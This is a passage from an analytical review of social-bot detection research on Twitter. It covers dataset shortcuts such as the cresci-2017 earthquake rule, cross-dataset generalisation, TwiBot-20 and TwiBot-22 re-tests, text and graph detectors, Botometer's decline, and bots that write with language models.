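Researchers often don't report whether they resampled their data before or after splitting it. Intharah and colleagues examined 110 papers that applied methods such as SMOTE to practical problems. In 46, the researchers resampled the whole dataset before splitting it, and in another 23 the order was unclear. For the Twitter accounts, the random forest's 98.39% is the safer figure to cite because it involved no resampling, so the order could not have affected it.

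## Performance on other data and the detectors that followed

The bots and humans in cresci-2017 turned out to be very easy to tell apart. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) classified an account as human if its tweets contained the word "earthquake" and as a bot otherwise. This rule was right 98% of the time. The best published result on the dataset, which they credited to Kudugunta and Ferrara, was only two percentage points higher.

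### The earthquake rule

Hays and colleagues trained decision trees limited to four questions. The training program picks each question by finding the feature that best separates bots from humans. Every word in the tweets was a possible feature, and in cresci-2017 one word was enough to separate the two groups.

They then looked at some of the human accounts to find out why. These users had tweeted about an earthquake, and an automated account had replied to ask about their situation. The dataset's creators confirmed that the accounts came from an earlier project on gathering reports of natural disasters through Twitter. The users were labeled human because they had answered, so they were not a random sample of Twitter users.

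The comparison with Kudugunta and Ferrara is inexact because Hays and colleagues probably attributed AdaBoost's score to a neural network. They describe the best result as almost perfect and credit it to a deep neural network that used text. The contextual LSTM, which classified single tweets, reached at most 96.33% accuracy, while AdaBoost reached 99.81% using ten profile fields and no text. Hays and colleagues took the highest score in each paper, which would explain the mix-up.

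They also used all 10,894 bots in cresci-2017, including the older spam accounts and purchased followers, whereas Kudugunta and Ferrara used 4,912. Labeling every account a bot would be 75.8% accurate on the larger set and 58.6% accurate on the smaller one. The published figures imply that a one-question rule would score about 97% on Kudugunta and Ferrara's accounts if it worked equally well on every kind of bot. Their random forest scored 98.39% without resampling.

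The earthquake rule can't explain their results. The account-level classifiers didn't use the tweets, and the contextual LSTM took one tweet at a time as input. If each human account had mentioned an earthquake once, the word would have appeared in about one human tweet in 2,400. But the rule does show that the human accounts came from a narrow source, so they may have had other things in common that a classifier could use. Hays and colleagues found another question that, on its own, worked about as well.

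### Testing on a different dataset

Hays and colleagues trained random forests on each of their datasets and tested them on each of the others, using up to four counts (followers, accounts followed, tweets and lists). Most of the results were no better than guessing, which is evidence that the differences between bots and humans in cresci-2017 are not found in every dataset.

They then trained on all but one of the datasets and tested on the one left out. The table gives some of the results as balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly, so guessing scores 50%.

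| Dataset left out | Where its accounts came from | Test accounts from the training datasets | Accounts from the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| gilani-2017 | Twitter's live stream | 78% | 52% |
| rtbust-2019 | Users who retweeted Italian tweets | 76% | 53% |
| TwiBot-20 | The networks around well-known users | 78% | 55% |
| caverlee-2011 | Decoy accounts set up to attract spammers | 71% | 57% |
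| midterm-2018 | Discussion of the 2018 US elections | 77% | 77% |
| cresci-2017 | Several spam campaigns and the earthquake study | 75% | 84% |

The good result for cresci-2017 is probably misleading, because that dataset shares accounts with others in the collection. Its fake followers, for example, also appear in cresci-2015.

These tests are most relevant to Kudugunta and Ferrara's account-level classifiers, which used the same kind of profile data. Hays and colleagues thought it implausible that neural networks would transfer much better, but they did not test any neural networks.

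### The reply from the dataset's creators

In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2023) responded to an earlier draft by Hays and colleagues, accusing them of information leakage, which means giving a classifier information that it would not have in real use. They argued that the tree relied on knowledge of the keyword used to collect the human accounts. They also called the comparison with detectors built to find bots in general unfair, because each tree was tailored to one dataset and would be useless on any other.

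The leakage charge seems weak. Hays and colleagues report that they discovered the meaning of "earthquake" after training the tree, and the word appeared in the tweets, where any text classifier could have found it. The complaint about fairness is stronger, but Hays and colleagues had already said that their trees, which they meant as a test of the data, were not useful bot detectors. Cresci and colleagues accept that the trees show some bias in the datasets. They consider it "safe to assume" that more complex detectors generalise better, but they don't test this.

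Both sides agree that supervised detectors, which learn from labelled examples, do poorly on bots unlike those in their training data. Cresci and colleagues point out that they and others had been saying so for years. Hays and colleagues blame this weakness on the way researchers collect and label accounts. Cresci and colleagues answer that one operator usually runs many bots for one purpose, so the bots are bound to resemble one another, and that nobody can draw a representative sample of bots when an unknown number remain hidden.

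That is a good explanation of why the Rome bots are all alike, but it does not explain the earthquake rule. In that case the human accounts had something in common because of how researchers found them.

### Italian as a possible shortcut

Language may have been a more useful clue than earthquakes for the contextual LSTM. Hays and colleagues note that the Rome election bots sent many tweets in Italian, and Cresci and colleagues say that the human accounts tweeted in English. The Rome bots wrote 1,610,176 of the 3,457,344 bot tweets, or 47%.

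If all the Rome bots' tweets were in Italian and all the other tweets were in English, a classifier that labeled Italian tweets as bot and English tweets as human would correctly label 8,377,522 human tweets and 1,610,176 bot tweets. Its accuracy would be 84.4%, higher than the 80.42% that Kudugunta and Ferrara's best metadata classifier achieved without resampling. Always answering "human" scores 70.8% and the best contextual LSTM scores 96.33%, so language alone could account for up to about half of the LSTM's improvement over always answering "human".

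The real share is probably smaller, since some of the Rome bots' tweets will have been song titles, links or English. But the network could easily have learned to tell Italian from English. Italian words mostly occur with other Italian words, so their GloVe vectors are probably alike. Kudugunta and Ferrara could have checked this by reporting accuracy for each campaign separately. If the network did much better on the Rome bots than on the Amazon and Talnts bots, language would be a likely reason.

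### Two re-tests with very different results

Researchers have since re-tested the paper's methods on newer accounts. In *TwiBot-20*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) started from 40 users in politics, business, entertainment and sports and followed their links outwards to other accounts. They collected 229,573 accounts in 2020, of which 11,826 have labels. They labelled Twitter-verified accounts as human and relied mainly on paid annotators for the rest.

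The same group later built a dataset of one million accounts, which Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022) describe in *TwiBot-22*. Experts labelled 1,000 of the accounts, and a combination of hand-written rules and trained models labelled the others. The resulting labels were 90.5% accurate on expert-labelled accounts held back for testing.

Both studies include a row for Kudugunta and Ferrara's method. In both, the researchers trained it from scratch on each dataset, so a low score does not mean that a classifier trained on old bots failed to recognise new ones.

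| | cresci-2017 | TwiBot-20 | TwiBot-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-test in the TwiBot-20 study | 98.0% | 81.7% | – |
| Re-test in the TwiBot-22 study | 88.3% | 59.6% | 65.9% |
| Same answer for every account (TwiBot-22 study's test sets) | about 76% | about 54% | about 71% |

The two rows differ by 22 points on TwiBot-20 because they describe different classifiers. In the first study, Feng and colleagues combined an LSTM that read tweets with data about the user, roughly like the contextual LSTM, except that it classified accounts. In the second, they list the method as "F", their code for methods that use profile data and do not read text. Their appendix summarises both halves of Kudugunta and Ferrara's paper, which leaves some doubt about what they ran, but the code repository, *TwiBot-22*, labels the method "SMOTENN, random forest". The lower row is therefore a result for the account-level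 classifier, not the contextual LSTM.

Kudugunta and Ferrara's own random forest had reached 99.37% accuracy with SMOTENN, 11 points more than in the re-test on cresci-2017. Part of the gap may come from the extra kinds of bot in the re-test, and part from whether the data were resampled before or after the split. In the re-test, the classifier made about 15 errors for every 100 bots, missing about 14 bots and wrongly flagging about one human. Since the overall error rate was 11.7%, bots must have made up about 76% of the test accounts, the same share as in the whole dataset. Resampling before the split would have brought that share closer to half, so Feng and colleagues seem to have correctly left the test accounts unresampled.

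On TwiBot-20, the random forest found only a third of the bots. On TwiBot-22, it did worse than a rule that calls every account human. (Bots are 14% of that dataset but seem to be about 29% of its test accounts. A detector that flagged almost nobody was right 70.6% of the time.)

The 59.6% is suspiciously low, though. Hays and colleagues found that checking only whether Twitter had verified an account gives 82% accuracy on TwiBot-20, which is unsurprising because the dataset's creators had labelled every verified account human. Verification is also one of Kudugunta and Ferrara's ten profile fields, so a random forest that used all ten should have come close to 82%. Either the re-test left the field out or the resampling reduced accuracy. In both cases, the figure is a poor guide to what the original features can do.

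The better result of 81.7% calls for the same caution, because checking whether an account is verified gives almost the same result by itself. If the user data in that version included verified status, the LSTM may have added little.

### Text models and graph networks

Later text-based detectors mostly replaced the LSTM with larger networks. A BiLSTM processes a text in both directions, so its representation of each word can reflect the words before and after it. RoBERTa, a version of the language model BERT, is pretrained on a large body of unlabelled text. The vector it gives a word depends on the surrounding words, whereas GloVe gives "cheap" the same vector in an advertisement and in an insult.

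The TwiBot-22 study compares these models with others under the same conditions:

| Detector | What it uses | cresci-2017 | TwiBot-20 | TwiBot-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | Tweets | 89.3% | 71.3% | 70.2% |
| RoBERTa | Tweets and profile description | 97.2% | 75.5% | 72.1% |
| Random forest (SGBot) | Profile data | 92.1% | 81.6% | 75.1% |
| BotRGCN | Text, profile data and follow links | – | 85.8% | 79.7% |

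RoBERTa scored 97.2% on cresci-2017, but on TwiBot-22 it found only 12% of the bots, and its accuracy was about one percentage point higher than if it had labeled every account human. The random forest in the third row did better than both text models on the two newer datasets. It comes from the profile-only method that Yang and colleagues designed to process millions of accounts a day.

Feng and colleagues had taken a similar gap in their 2021 results as a sign that detectors need more kinds of information to handle realistic data. That may be right, but at least some of the advantage of profile data on TwiBot-20 must come from the rule that verified accounts are human, which a model given only text cannot use.

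BotRGCN treats Twitter as a graph, with accounts as points and follow relationships as the lines between them. It turns each account's tweets, description and profile data into a vector, then updates that vector using the vectors of the account's followers and the accounts it follows, with separate weights for the two relationships. An account with an ordinary profile and harmless tweets can get a high bot score because the accounts around it look automated.

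To measure the graph's contribution, Feng and colleagues removed it and kept the other inputs. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.6% on TwiBot-20 and from 79.7% to 75.4% on TwiBot-22. The links help, but most of the performance on TwiBot-20 comes from other information. The 82.6% accuracy without the graph is again close to the 82% from the verification question.

TwiBot-22 may also favor some graph networks, which makes it a problem to rank them with it. Three of the seven models that helped label its accounts were graph networks, including one of the type BotRGCN relies on, and they represented accounts the way BotRGCN does. Even with this possible advantage, BotRGCN found fewer than half of the TwiBot-22 bots.

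Graph detectors also require more data collection than Kudugunta and Ferrara's approach. They use data on who follows whom, which takes many more requests to Twitter than BotOrNot made for an account's recent tweets.

### Later versions of Botometer

Botometer also did poorly on the new datasets. Feng and colleagues measured its accuracy at 96.0% on cresci-2017 and 55.8% on TwiBot-20 in the 2021 study, and at 49.9% on TwiBot-22 a year later. They concluded that bots had evolved to evade it.

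Part of the fall may have more ordinary causes. Botometer was a finished service and, unlike the other detectors, was not retrained for these tests. Its developers also used the cresci-2017 bots as training data, at least by the 2020 version, so its high score on that dataset may partly reflect training on the same accounts. The people who labelled TwiBot-20 may also have defined bots differently from those who labelled Botometer's training data.

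To detect unfamiliar bots, the developers of the 2020 version trained a separate classifier for each of several types, such as spammers, fake followers and political bots, and combined their scores. A new spam bot could then be detected if it resembled other spam bots, even if it didn't look like an average of all known bots.

Hays and colleagues tested the assumption behind this design. Simple decision trees separated most types of bot from humans, with 89% accuracy for spammers and 94% for fake followers. But bots of the same type differed greatly between datasets. A tree with at most four levels of questions identified which of seven collections a spam account came from with 97% accuracy. Balanced accuracy, which counts each collection equally, was 75%, compared with less than 15% for guessing. A classifier trained on these spammers may therefore have learned to recognize the seven collections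 and not learned much about spammers in general.

Access to data then became the bigger obstacle. In 2023 Twitter, renamed X that year, ended free access to its API. Botometer could no longer look up accounts, as it had since 2014, and became an archive of scores calculated from older data. Researchers also lost the access they had used to build datasets such as TwiBot-22.

### Bots that write with language models

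This loss came at a bad time, because the text of bots was about to change. TwiBot-22 contains accounts collected between January and March 2022, several months before the release of ChatGPT. Yet *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) still uses that dataset. A model's accuracy on it cannot show how well the model recognises bots that write with current language models.

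The 2025 study also describes TwiBot-22's labels as 10.5% more accurate than TwiBot-20's. That figure appears to be the difference between 90.5%, the agreement of TwiBot-22's labels with experts, and 80%, the score that TwiBot-20's annotators had to beat on test questions with known answers. The 80% was a requirement for annotators and does not measure the accuracy of their labels.

Ferrara's "Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT" (2023) recommends looking for signs of coordination in networks and behaviour, across several platforms and kinds of media. This approach is closer to the comparison of groups that Cresci and colleagues favoured in 2017 than to judging an account by one tweet. Ferrara also suggested using AI agents to produce synthetic data for developing and testing detectors, which extends the idea behind SMOTE from rows of profile numbers to whole simulated accounts.

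Single-post detection can probably still work for a campaign that researchers have already identified. If hundreds of accounts post variations on the same message, a classifier trained on some of those posts should recognise many of the others without looking up the accounts. This is the situation that cresci-2017 represents best.

The evidence suggests that detecting unfamiliar bots from a single post is unreliable. RoBERTa missed seven-eighths of the bots in TwiBot-22 even though it used each account's tweets and profile description, and a classifier given one short post has less information. Language models make the task harder because they can produce different, fluent text for each account, so repeated slogans and clumsy wording no longer reveal the campaign. Even recognising machine-written text would not prove that an account is a bot, since people also use language models to write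 posts that they publish themselves.
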